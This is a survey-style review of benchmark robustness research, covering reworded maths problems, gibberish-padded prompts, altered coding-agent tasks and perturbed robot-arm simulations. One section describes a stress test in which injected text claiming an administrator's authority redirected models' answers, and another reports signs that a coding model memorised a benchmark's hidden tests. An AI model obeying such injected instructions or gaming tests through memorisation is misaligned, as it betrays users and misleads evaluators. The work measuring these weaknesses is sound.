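GPT-5 did much better on reworded school mathematics. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 models on 130 problems and 520 rewritten versions with new stories and variable names but the same numbers. For example, a problem about dog walkers became one about book collectors. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, equivalent to one problem out of 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not fall. Most open models lost between 2 and 6 points. The largest drop was 11.5 points, for OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model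 specialised in mathematics. The questions and settings differ too much from Brittlebench's to show that reasoning explains GPT-5's better result.

The size of the drop also depends on how carefully researchers reword the questions. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on MMLU questions in which another model had replaced words with synonyms or rearranged the sentences. Synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and rearrangement by 1.6 points. But the rewriting model sometimes changed technical terms it had been told to keep. In one example about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too. GPT-5 mini lost 9.3 points to synonyms on MMLU but only 4.0 on SQuAD, a reading test where the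 exact answer remains in the passage. Part of the MMLU drop therefore probably comes from damaged questions.

### Scores fall, but do rankings change?

A buyer who only wants to know which model is best could ignore these drops if every model lost about the same amount. Studies seem to conflict on whether rankings stay the same. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that two valid paraphrases of a task's instructions could produce very different rankings. In Brittlebench, a single change reordered the six open-weight models more than half the time. But Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that rankings hardly changed when they paraphrased the questions of six benchmarks.

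One study tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each question, all written by GPT-4o mini. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU. On average, a model changed its answer at least once across the six wordings on 15% to 30% of questions. But the models' rankings changed little. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses, was above 0.9 between the original and new rankings on every benchmark.

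Much of the conflict arises because Brittlebench and Lunardi and colleagues measure ranking changes differently. Six models form 15 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, Brittlebench counts the ranking as changed, although Kendall's tau is still 0.87. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, and about 28 of them could change order with tau still at 0.9. The rankings that Lunardi and colleagues describe as stable may well have changed by Brittlebench's standard.

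The studies also differed in the models they tested and the changes they made. Lunardi and colleagues included models with average scores from 87% down to 24%, about what guessing would achieve, and a drop of a few points cannot reorder models that far apart. The six models in Brittlebench were much closer in ability. Paraphrases were also the mildest changes for Brittlebench's open-weight models, while quotation marks and blank lines disturbed the rankings most. A benchmark can therefore distinguish a strong model from a weak one fairly reliably, but it can't rank models of similar ability if it uses only one wording per question.

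### Harder mathematics

Changing a problem's mathematics usually lowers scores more than changing its names. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced PutnamGAP, a benchmark built from problems in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students. One set of variants changes only names, while the other, called parametric variants, changes the mathematical setting but keeps the overall plan of the proof. OpenAI's o3 solved 51.5% of the original problems. Its score fell by 4.7 percentage points on the renamed problems and by 12.9 points, a quarter of its original score, on the parametric variants.

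All 18 models in the study lost accuracy on every type of variant. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* concludes that the main weakness is adapting a proof plan to a new setting, and that the difference between the two types of drop remained in the strongest models. A human control group would help interpret these results, because some students who know a proof would also struggle to adapt it.

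*MathAdv* (2026) found a similar pattern in theorem proving. Experts rewrote the problems by hand, both in ordinary language and in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Most models more often solved the original and failed the equivalent version than the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 and Goedel-Prover-V2 failed the new versions of several problems they had originally solved, and solved none they had originally failed. The counts are small, but such one-sided results suggest a real drop more than noise.

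In both of these benchmarks, the original solution method should still work. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) also tests problems where it does not. It starts from problems at the highest difficulty level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and has two sets of 279 variants. Simple variants can be solved with the original method, while hard variants look almost the same as the original but need a different method. The following example, which is not from the benchmark, has the same structure as a real item but is easier. In each version, x and y are positive numbers.

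| Version | Problem | Does an equal split work? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x + y = 12. What is the largest possible value of xy? | Yes, x = y = 6 | 36 |
| Simple variant | x + y = 20. What is the largest possible value of xy? | Yes, x = y = 10 | 100 |
| Hard variant | x + y = 12. What is the largest possible value of x²y? | No, it gives only 216 | 256 |

The shortcut for the original is to split the total equally. In the hard variant, x counts twice in the product, so it should get a larger share. One way to find that share is to write x²y as 4 × (x/2) × (x/2) × y. The three factors x/2, x/2 and y add up to 12, so their product is largest when each is 4. Then x = 8 and y = 4, and the answer is 64 × 4 = 256. A model that reuses the equal split from the original will answer 216.

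On the hard variants, o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. Some of this drop is to be expected, because *MATH-Perturb* describes the hard variants as needing more difficult problem-solving skills. But models also often applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. They did this more when the prompt included the original problem and its solution as an example, even though a worked example should help with a problem that is merely harder.

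### Steady averages and unstable answers

Individual answers may change even when the average score doesn't. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put random strings of letters, totaling about 10,000 tokens (word fragments), in front of benchmark questions. They asked each question 20 times without the random text and 20 times with it, using each of ten passages twice.

From these runs they estimated how much the chance of a correct answer had changed for each question. A fall from 90% to 60%, for example, is a change of 30 points. They averaged the size of these changes, ignoring direction, and separately averaged the drop on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The table gives their results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with reasoning switched off.

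| Model | Score without gibberish | Change in average score | Average change per question, up or down | Average drop on worst-affected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score barely changed because the model gained about as much on some questions as it lost on others. Random variation between runs would also make some questions appear to change, and picking out the worst tenth would exaggerate this. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated the experiment using only runs without gibberish and subtracted the apparent effect. The last two columns show the change beyond this estimated noise.

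It would be hard to predict which questions will be affected. The changes in one model did not correlate with those in another, and ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than clear ones. Questions that a model already answered inconsistently tended to change more, but in either direction. The length of the added gibberish also mattered, though even ten tokens had some effect. More realistic material, including random web pages and earlier questions with their answers, also made answers unstable. An agent that reads long files and search results takes in plenty of such material.

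Reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 almost as stable as GPT-5.5, but raising the level from medium to high did not reduce the drop on the worst-affected questions for either model. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) similarly concludes that average accuracy can hide unstable answers to paraphrased questions. It recommends reporting three figures: the share of questions a model gets right in every wording (the all-variants score), its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it gets right in at least one wording.

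### Conflicting instructions and impossible questions

Golsefid's August 2026 study compared many kinds of change by expanding the same 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 tests. It gave these to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash handled paraphrases, typing errors, new formatting and extra text well, even at the most severe level. All four models had trouble with conflicting instructions and with questions that have no valid answer.

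The conflicting instructions had five levels of strength, from a mild suggestion to a line that claimed an administrator's authority to override the task. On the weighted score, o4-mini fell from 98% to 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 94% to 74%, GPT-4o mini from 89% to 69% and Phi-4-mini from 72% to 56%. The strongest instructions are closer to attacks than to small perturbations, and a person might also obey a message that seemed to come from an administrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini lost more than a fifth of their baseline accuracy only at the strongest level, but GPT-4o mini did so at the second level, where the added text only hints at the wrong operation.

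When an unanswerable question left out essential information, the models flagged the gap in 92% to 95% of cases. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged an impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time. Such a question might ask how many loaves are left after a baker sells 30 of the 24 she has baked. The models usually did the subtraction and gave a number.

The prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have encouraged the models to answer anyway. That can't be the main reason, because they still pointed out missing information under the same prompt. An impossible premise, unlike a missing number, leaves everything needed for the calculation in place. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four models on ordinary problems, identified the impossible premise 47% of the time, so higher scores on the original questions did not bring better recognition of this fault.

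## How do coding agents handle slightly changed tasks?

A coding agent answers with a *patch*, a set of changes, sometimes hundreds of lines long, to an existing program. This gives researchers more to vary than an exam question does. They can change the request, the starting code, or the surrounding files while the agent works. They can also keep the task the same and test the patch more thoroughly.

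### New requirements and new starting code

Datacurve released DeepSWE, the benchmark in the opening case, around the end of May 2026. Earlier coding benchmarks took their tasks from the public history of open-source projects, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. Datacurve wrote new tasks for existing projects and, according to Epoch AI, never sent the solutions to those projects, which makes models less likely to have seen them in training. VentureBeat reports that DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines across seven files on average, compared with 120 lines across five files for the older SWE-bench Pro, although DeepSWE's instructions are less than half as long. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices.

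On 20 October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, a set of 89 altered DeepSWE tasks. Each asks for something slightly different from the original or begins from different code, and the Los adjusted the model answers and grading tests accordingly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November paper by Qin and colleagues, reports that these changes sharply reduced many agents' scores. Qin and colleagues also repeated the comparison with two agents, which is where the opening case comes from. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Because the replication covered only two agents, it can't show whether others handle the changes better.

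Drops of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Qin and colleagues made four attempts at each original task and two at each changed one. A pessimistic estimate assumes that repeated attempts at a task always give the same result, and that success on an original task is unrelated to success on its variant. Under those assumptions, the standard error of the drop is about 7 points for DeepSeek and 6 for Kimi. Both drops are still about two standard errors or more, and the true standard errors are probably smaller.

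One of the MaxxBench changes requires lowercase filenames. For example, an agent might be asked to add an export command to an accounting program. In the original task, the command saves each report under its title, so "Budget" becomes "Budget.csv". In the variant, the file must be "budget.csv". The agent has to convert the title both when it saves the file and wherever the program later looks for it. It also has to decide what to do with two reports called "Budget" and "BUDGET", which now have the same filename. If the agent writes several hundred correct lines but leaves the capital B, the whole attempt fails, so a drop of 13 points doesn't mean that 13% more of the code was wrong.

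### Are the changed tasks harder in themselves?

Qin and colleagues suggest that the two models may have overfitted to the benchmark. This is plausible, especially since they also found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had memorized hidden tests from another benchmark. But a new requirement can also add work, such as resolving the clash between "Budget" and "BUDGET", and the replication has no control that separates the two explanations.

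Competent programmers could attempt both versions, but that would be expensive for tasks of this size. A cheaper control is to test models whose developers finished training them before DeepSWE came out, since those models cannot have learned the original tasks. If their scores also drop by about 13 points, the changed tasks are probably harder. If their scores drop by 3, most of the newer models' drop needs another explanation. The comparison is imperfect because older models are usually weaker, and weaker models may perform worse with any extra requirement. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing some new tasks in both versions and testing current agents on them before publishing either.

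The updated tests need checking too. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, says DeepSWE's grading programs are meant to accept any implementation of the requested behaviour. If the tests for a variant are stricter, they will reject some correct patches and cause part of the drop in scores.

A good test of how agents handle changed starting code keeps everything else the same. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this design for a related question in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They gave each agent the same task and tests twice, starting once from code written by human developers and once from code the agent itself had changed in earlier tasks. Across five coding systems, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The request didn't change, so it cannot explain the difference.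 However, two-thirds of the agent-made starting points already failed earlier tests, which is a larger disturbance than most small perturbations.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (August 2026), Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues rewrote the code around real software bugs and then asked agents to fix the bugs. The rewrites changed neither the request nor the program's behaviour, so the requirements were no harder. The researchers used 14 kinds of rewriting. Some resemble ordinary tidying by a programmer, such as changing "if the invoice is paid, ship the order, otherwise wait" to "if the invoice is not paid, wait, otherwise ship the order". Others are less natural, such as splitting a piece of text into two parts that the program joins again. Two kinds add unused code that contains a term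 from the bug report, so an agent that searches for the term also finds the decoy.

For each variant, a program randomly picked three of the 14 kinds of rewriting and applied them to randomly chosen files, always including the files that the reference solution edits. The rewriting typically affected about 7% of the lines, not counting added code. Mahmud and colleagues checked that each variant passed and failed the same tests as the original. They also applied every kind of rewriting throughout three large projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed.

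The 54 bugs came from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI dropped the latter, a set of 500 tasks, in February 2026 because of leakage and flawed tests (OpenAI, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked on both benchmarks in two harnesses, mini-SWE agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, which makes 16 configurations. Each agent attempted every original bug 20 times and each of its 20 variants once, for 17,280 attempts in total. The table gives averages over the four models.

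| Harness | Benchmark | Success on originals | Drop on variants, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.7 |
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 |

The success rates are high partly because Mahmud and colleagues chose bugs that Claude Opus 4.5 can fix. Scores fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in 6. Chance alone would typically produce at most one significant result among 16, so the effect is real. But it is small, and much smaller than the drop on MaxxBench, although the models and tasks also differ. The pattern resembles the one in mathematics, where changing a problem lowers scores more than renaming its variables.

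The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The same model in the same harness lost only 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen lost 0.2 points on Verified in mini-SWE agent but 5.2 in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the model, harness and codebase together. Some of these differences may be noise, since 10 of the 16 drops were too small to distinguish from zero. Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that a model that is robust in one harness will be robust in another.

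Three of the 26 bugs account for about two-thirds of the 6.7-point drop. The drop on those three averaged roughly 39 points, or about eight of the 20 attempts. No bug became harder in all eight combinations of model and harness.

Agents also spent more on the variants they solved, which the success rate alone doesn't show. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of a successful attempt rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23%, while the number of steps rose by 9.9% at most. The agents were reading more text at each step.

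Mahmud and colleagues read the records of 20 attempts to see what went wrong. Opus searched one project for a term from the bug report, and the decoys misled it. In another project it tidied up the odd code, which made its patch larger and riskier. When a test failed, Kimi wrongly attributed the failure to a split piece of text and submitted a faulty patch without trying to repair it. MiniMax searched the project's history, found the commit that had introduced the odd code, and undid it before finishing its work. Undoing the changes is sensible, but the agent then solves the original task, so the study may understate how much the rewriting would hurt an agent that couldn't undo it.

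All the code was in Python, and the rewriting was random, not adversarial.

### Changes while the agent is working

Programmers often work on a project while colleagues are editing it. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding systems on changes that arrive partway through a task. After the agent has taken a set number of actions, the test software saves its history and files and restores them twice. One copy of the agent continues with no change, and the other continues after an update to the project, its tools or its instructions. Because both copies have the same history, differences in how the agent began cannot affect the comparison.

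The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change, and introduces each change at nine points. The table shows selected results. The last column shows how often an agent that succeeded without the change also succeeded with it.

| System | Success without the change | Success with the change | Successes retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
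| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.2% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

All 17 systems did worse after the change. The four from OpenAI and Anthropic ran in their makers' own apps at a very high reasoning setting, while the others ran in a different setup with a limit on the length of each response. Each row therefore shows the result for a model and its setup together.

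Random variation between runs explains only part of the lost successes. If the change had no effect, the two copies would be two attempts from the same starting point. By the inequality for repeated trials, GPT-6 Astra would then repeat a success at least 67% of the time, its average success rate, but it did so only 30% of the time. The same minimum for Kimi K2.6 is 20.5%, so its higher retention doesn't show that it adapts better than Astra.

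The requirements the agents faced after the change matter more for interpreting the drop. The agents had to finish the task, keep any work that was still valid, and in many cases check the current state of the project before editing anything. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol was adding a power function to a data-processing program when a maintainer replaced the program's list of operations with a version protected by locks. The agent succeeded because it read the new code, registered its function there and kept the locks. In a scenario based on the web framework Django, a collaborator added a feature that controls when the software may combine certain database operations. The agent used this feature at first but then removed it while fixing the original bug, and all 39 of the original tests passed anyway.

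Agents handled visible edits to code best. When a user added code in the area the agent was working on, Kimi K3 succeeded in 63.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60.8%. In two of the 12 categories, no system ever succeeded both with and without the change. In one, a tool or login session changed so that earlier ways of calling it stopped working. In the other, the agent had outdated information about the project, such as an old test result.

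A score of zero for all 17 systems could also mean that the checks are too demanding. Huang and colleagues confirmed that every scenario has at least one valid solution using the agent's own tools, but that doesn't show how often a competent programmer would find one. In a scenario based on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that passed the original tests, but it failed the scenario partly because it hadn't rechecked the latest information before editing. A programmer who worked this way might consider the job done. The stricter standard is reasonable for safety-critical work, because code that happens to be right is poor evidence of reliability if its author relied on an outdated test result.

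The timing of the change mattered most for the strongest systems. GPT-6 Astra's rate of success in both copies was 20 points lower when the change came late rather than early, and Claude Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower. Several open-weight systems did slightly better with late changes.

Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the systems by telling the agents that something had changed, giving them an up-to-date view of the project, and deleting the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the rate of paired success by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. Deleting the old conversation was the most helpful step for four of the five systems, which suggests that the agents were relying too much on what they had read earlier. Giving the agents more tokens helped less. With 16 times as many, the rate of paired success was still between 7% and 12%, and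 nearly all of the gain came from the first fourfold increase.

### Stricter tests for the same patches

An agent's score can also fall because the tests get stricter, even when the task and the agent's patches stay the same. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. These came from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%). The score of TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

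The projects' developers wrote the original tests to check one particular fix. To find gaps in these tests, Yu and colleagues first looked for lines affected by the fix that no test ran, and had a language model write tests for them. Then they had the model write incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch these patches.

One Django task shows the kind of error that the old tests missed. The agent has to change how Django passes a password to a database program, using a function that accepts only text. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text. A password stored as a number would cause an error unless the patch converts it to text first, and 25 of the accepted patches left out the conversion. Unlike a mathematical proof, tests cover only the inputs someone has thought of.

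Stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where the tests required details of the reference solution that a correct patch might not share. They corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. The conclusion doesn't depend on the corrections, because the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15%, when the 53 tasks are left out. Choosing a harder benchmark doesn't solve the problem either. The conference slides for *SWE-ABS* (2026) report that the stronger tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 64.7% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks examined, compared with 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

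This experiment changes the grading but not the task, and it doesn't rerun the agents. The drop shows that their original scores were too high, but it doesn't measure how well they adapt to changed tasks.

However, weak tests on the original tasks can make an agent seem to do worse when the tasks are changed. Suppose an agent passes 75 of 100 original tasks, but a fifth of those passes are wrong patches that weak tests accepted, so it solved only 60. If researchers write variants of equal difficulty and grade them with thorough tests, the agent's score will drop by about 15 points to 60%. That is about as large as the drop in the MaxxBench replication, even though this agent handles both versions equally well. DeepSWE's tests may be much better than those of SWE-bench Verified, because Datacurve wrote them for grading. To check, researchers could regrade the original DeepSWE patches with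 the MaxxBench tests, leaving out the parts that cover the changed requirements. Where only the requirements differ, the agents would not need to attempt the tasks again.

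## What happens when a robot's or agent's surroundings change?

A coding agent's surroundings are files, tools and messages. A robot also depends on the position of its camera, the lighting and where its arm starts. Researchers often study changes in these conditions with LIBERO, a benchmark that simulates a robot arm handling household objects. It has 40 tasks in four groups of ten (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). In one task, the robot must pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin and put it on the plate.

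The systems under test are *vision-language-action models*. Such a model receives camera images, a written instruction and, in many designs, the robot arm's reported position. It outputs a short series of movements, each specifying how far to shift and turn the hand and whether to open or close the gripper. Developers usually take a model that can already interpret images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, for example, divides each component of a movement into 256 possible values and predicts the components one by one, as a language model predicts words. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts a whole series of movements at once.

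### Moved cameras and new starting positions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, object layout, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. The table shows success rates for four of the models, in percent.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting position | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
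|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |

Fei and colleagues summarise the worst results as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. That fits π0 and UniVLA, but OpenVLA-OFT stayed above 30% in every category. The changes also don't all seem modest. Some turn the camera by only 2 degrees, but others double its distance from the scene or move it up to 75 degrees around the table.

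A second camera, mounted on the robot's wrist, made a large difference. When the outside camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. These models therefore tolerate new lighting in large part because the wrist camera stays close to the objects and captures little of the change.

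Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per condition. Suppose the model keeps 60% of its successes when the camera is moved and 80% when noise is added to the image. If the two effects were independent, it would keep 48% under both changes. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than independence would predict, so tests of one change at a time overestimate how well a robot handles several at once.

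### Why robustness to rewording was a bad sign

Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only about 16 points. To test whether the drop was small because the models understood language well, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. Its success rate hardly changed on the Object tasks and fell clearly only on the Long tasks.

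When the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the models usually went on fetching the original object. In one run, the robot was told to get butter and picked up the soup. A model that ignores its instruction will pass any test that rewords it without changing the task, so the problem appeared only when the correct action changed.

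The models had apparently learned to recognise a scene and repeat the movements that went with it. Another test supports this, because extra objects on the table made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target object lowered success sharply, which suggests they had learned where the target usually was.

A similar weakness appears on a real robot. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a newer relative of π0, to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by five centimetres. It did both almost perfectly but failed when asked to rotate the banana. The demonstrations never showed one skill with two objects, so the model could learn both tasks without separating the skill from the object. Tsagkas and colleagues also designed a model to keep the two separate, and it transferred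 the skill reliably.

### Which comparisons with the 2026 result are fair?

A year after *LIBERO-Plus*, *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, ABot-M0, on all 10,030 variants in the published benchmark. The model had trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, with no extra training for the changes. It succeeded on 8,027 variants (80.0%), with one attempt at each.

The 80% is best compared with the older models' scores on the same 10,030 variants. The highest of these without extra training was OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. OpenVLA-OFT and the newer model both solve about 97% of the unchanged tasks, so the gain of about 10 points does not come from better performance on the original tasks. Comparing the 80% with "below 30%" would greatly exaggerate the progress, because the 80% is an average over all seven kinds of change and the lower figure describes only the most harmful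 ones.

| Kind of change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT variant with extra training | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 92.8% | 65.7% |
| Starting position | 31.9% | 30.3% | 60.8% |
| Instruction wording | 79.5% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Background | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 75.8% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
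| All variants | 69.6% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The middle column shows what benchmark-targeted training can do. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with altered scenes, including new camera angles 5 degrees away from those in the test, but no new starting positions. They compare it with a version trained on all four task groups together, which scored 55.6% on camera changes and 21.7% on starting positions. The extra training added 37 points for cameras and only 9 for starting positions. Its total is almost the same as ABot-M0's, but ABot-M0 reached that total without such training and scores twice as high on new starting positions.

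The comparison is slightly unfair to the older models because Fei and colleagues removed variants that all or most of the 2025 models had solved. The benchmark therefore contains more of those models' failures than a random selection would. The effect seems small, since OpenVLA-OFT scored only about 3 points higher on camera changes and 5 points higher on starting positions in the earlier tests. Selection could explain part of the 10-point gain, but probably not all of it. Subtracting 80% from ABot-M0's 96.75% on unchanged tasks also overstates its drop, because many easy variants are missing.

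Comparing results by kind of change is reasonable because both papers have the same number of variants in each category. The number of variants in each of the four task groups differs between the papers, so comparing results on the Long tasks, for example, would be unreliable. ABot-M0's 84% on reworded instructions doesn't show whether it uses the instructions. To find out, researchers would have to ask it for a different object, as Fei and colleagues did with the older models.

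### Faults that the camera cannot see

A robot's own hardware changes too. Someone knocks a camera, the gripper pads wear down, or a technician remounts the arm a few centimetres to one side. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, left LIBERO's tasks and instructions alone and changed only the hardware and its setup. Their eleven kinds of change cover:

- the outside camera's angle, position and lens, and the mounting of the wrist camera
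- the calibration between camera and arm, the strength of the arm's movements and the rate at which it receives commands
- errors in the arm position reported to the model
- the position of the arm's base, the height of the table and the size of the gripper pads

Cui and colleagues tested nine models at five levels of fault severity, with 500 attempts per condition. For the eight models that ran all four task groups, average success fell from 93.2% with normal hardware to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the harshest. The mildest level turns the camera by 2 degrees or moves the base by 1 centimetre, and the harshest turns the camera by 25 degrees or moves the base by 15 centimetres. They chose these steps without measuring how much real robots drift, so 50.9% is not a forecast of performance in a factory, which would depend on how often each fault occurs.

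Miscalibration shows why some faults are hard to fix through training. Suppose the arm carries out every command in a coordinate frame rotated by 15 degrees. The model detects a bowl 10 centimetres ahead and correctly commands a movement of 10 centimetres forward, but the hand ends up 2.6 centimetres from the bowl. The first camera image is identical to one from a correctly calibrated robot, so it gives the model no sign of the fault.

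Training on altered images teaches a model to make the same movement when the picture looks different, but here the movement has to change even though the picture looks the same. Cui and colleagues could check the effect of such training directly because one of their models, OFT-Plus, is OpenVLA-OFT with further training on the LIBERO-Plus changes. The table gives average success over the five levels.

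| Hardware change | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Outside camera's angle | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Outside camera's position | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Wrist camera's mounting | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Calibration between camera and arm | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Rate of commands | 66.1% | 65.3% |

The training helped with faults in the outside camera but not with the invisible faults. It also did not help with faults in the wrist camera, even though they are plainly visible, because the training images had altered only the outside view.

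One model, X-VLA, was almost unaffected by the calibration fault and succeeded 96.8% of the time. Most of the others output relative movements ("10 centimetres forward"), while X-VLA outputs the position that the hand should reach. If the hand misses by 2.6 centimetres, the next command still targets the same point, and the same 15-degree error leaves the hand only 0.7 centimetres away. Cui and colleagues consider this the likely reason but note that X-VLA differs from the other models in other ways. However, X-VLA's success rate fell to about 30% when the outside camera moved.

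Slowing the commands lowered success more than any other single condition at the fourth level. The models had learned at 20 commands per second, where the arm completes only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives, so they learned to command movements much larger than necessary. At 5 commands per second, the arm completes about 64% of each requested movement and so overshoots. Average success fell to 15%.

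A robot could also fail because the changed task had become impossible. To check whether the task was still possible under the calibration fault, Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with commands that cancelled out the rotation. The replays succeeded about as often as on normal hardware, even at the harshest level of the fault. However, in about 5% of the attempts with altered cameras, an object the robot needed never appeared in the picture, so no model could be expected to do well.

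### How failure grows with severity

Engineers would like to infer from a robot's tolerance of slight blur how it will cope with more. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models, using 22 kinds of change at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of unchanged attempts and 40% to 63% of changed ones. The table shows success at each strength as a percentage of the same model's success rate without the change.

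| Model and change | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, motion blur | 67.0 | 35.6 | 0.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, motion blur | 60.5 | 28.6 | 2.2 |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | about 68 | about 68 | about 68 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, distracting instruction | 0.5 | near 0 | near 0 |

π0.5 and TBD-VLA looked equally robust under mild blur, but strong blur stopped one almost completely and left the other no worse than before. Performance sometimes declines gradually as conditions become less familiar, as Lohn argued in 2020, but the results under mild blur did not show which model would decline. OpenVLA-OFT failed abruptly, with no gradual decline, when given the distracting instruction. That failure also complicates the earlier finding about ignored instructions. OpenVLA-OFT could do many tasks with no instruction, but added text disrupted it, so its behaviour did depend on the words in some way.

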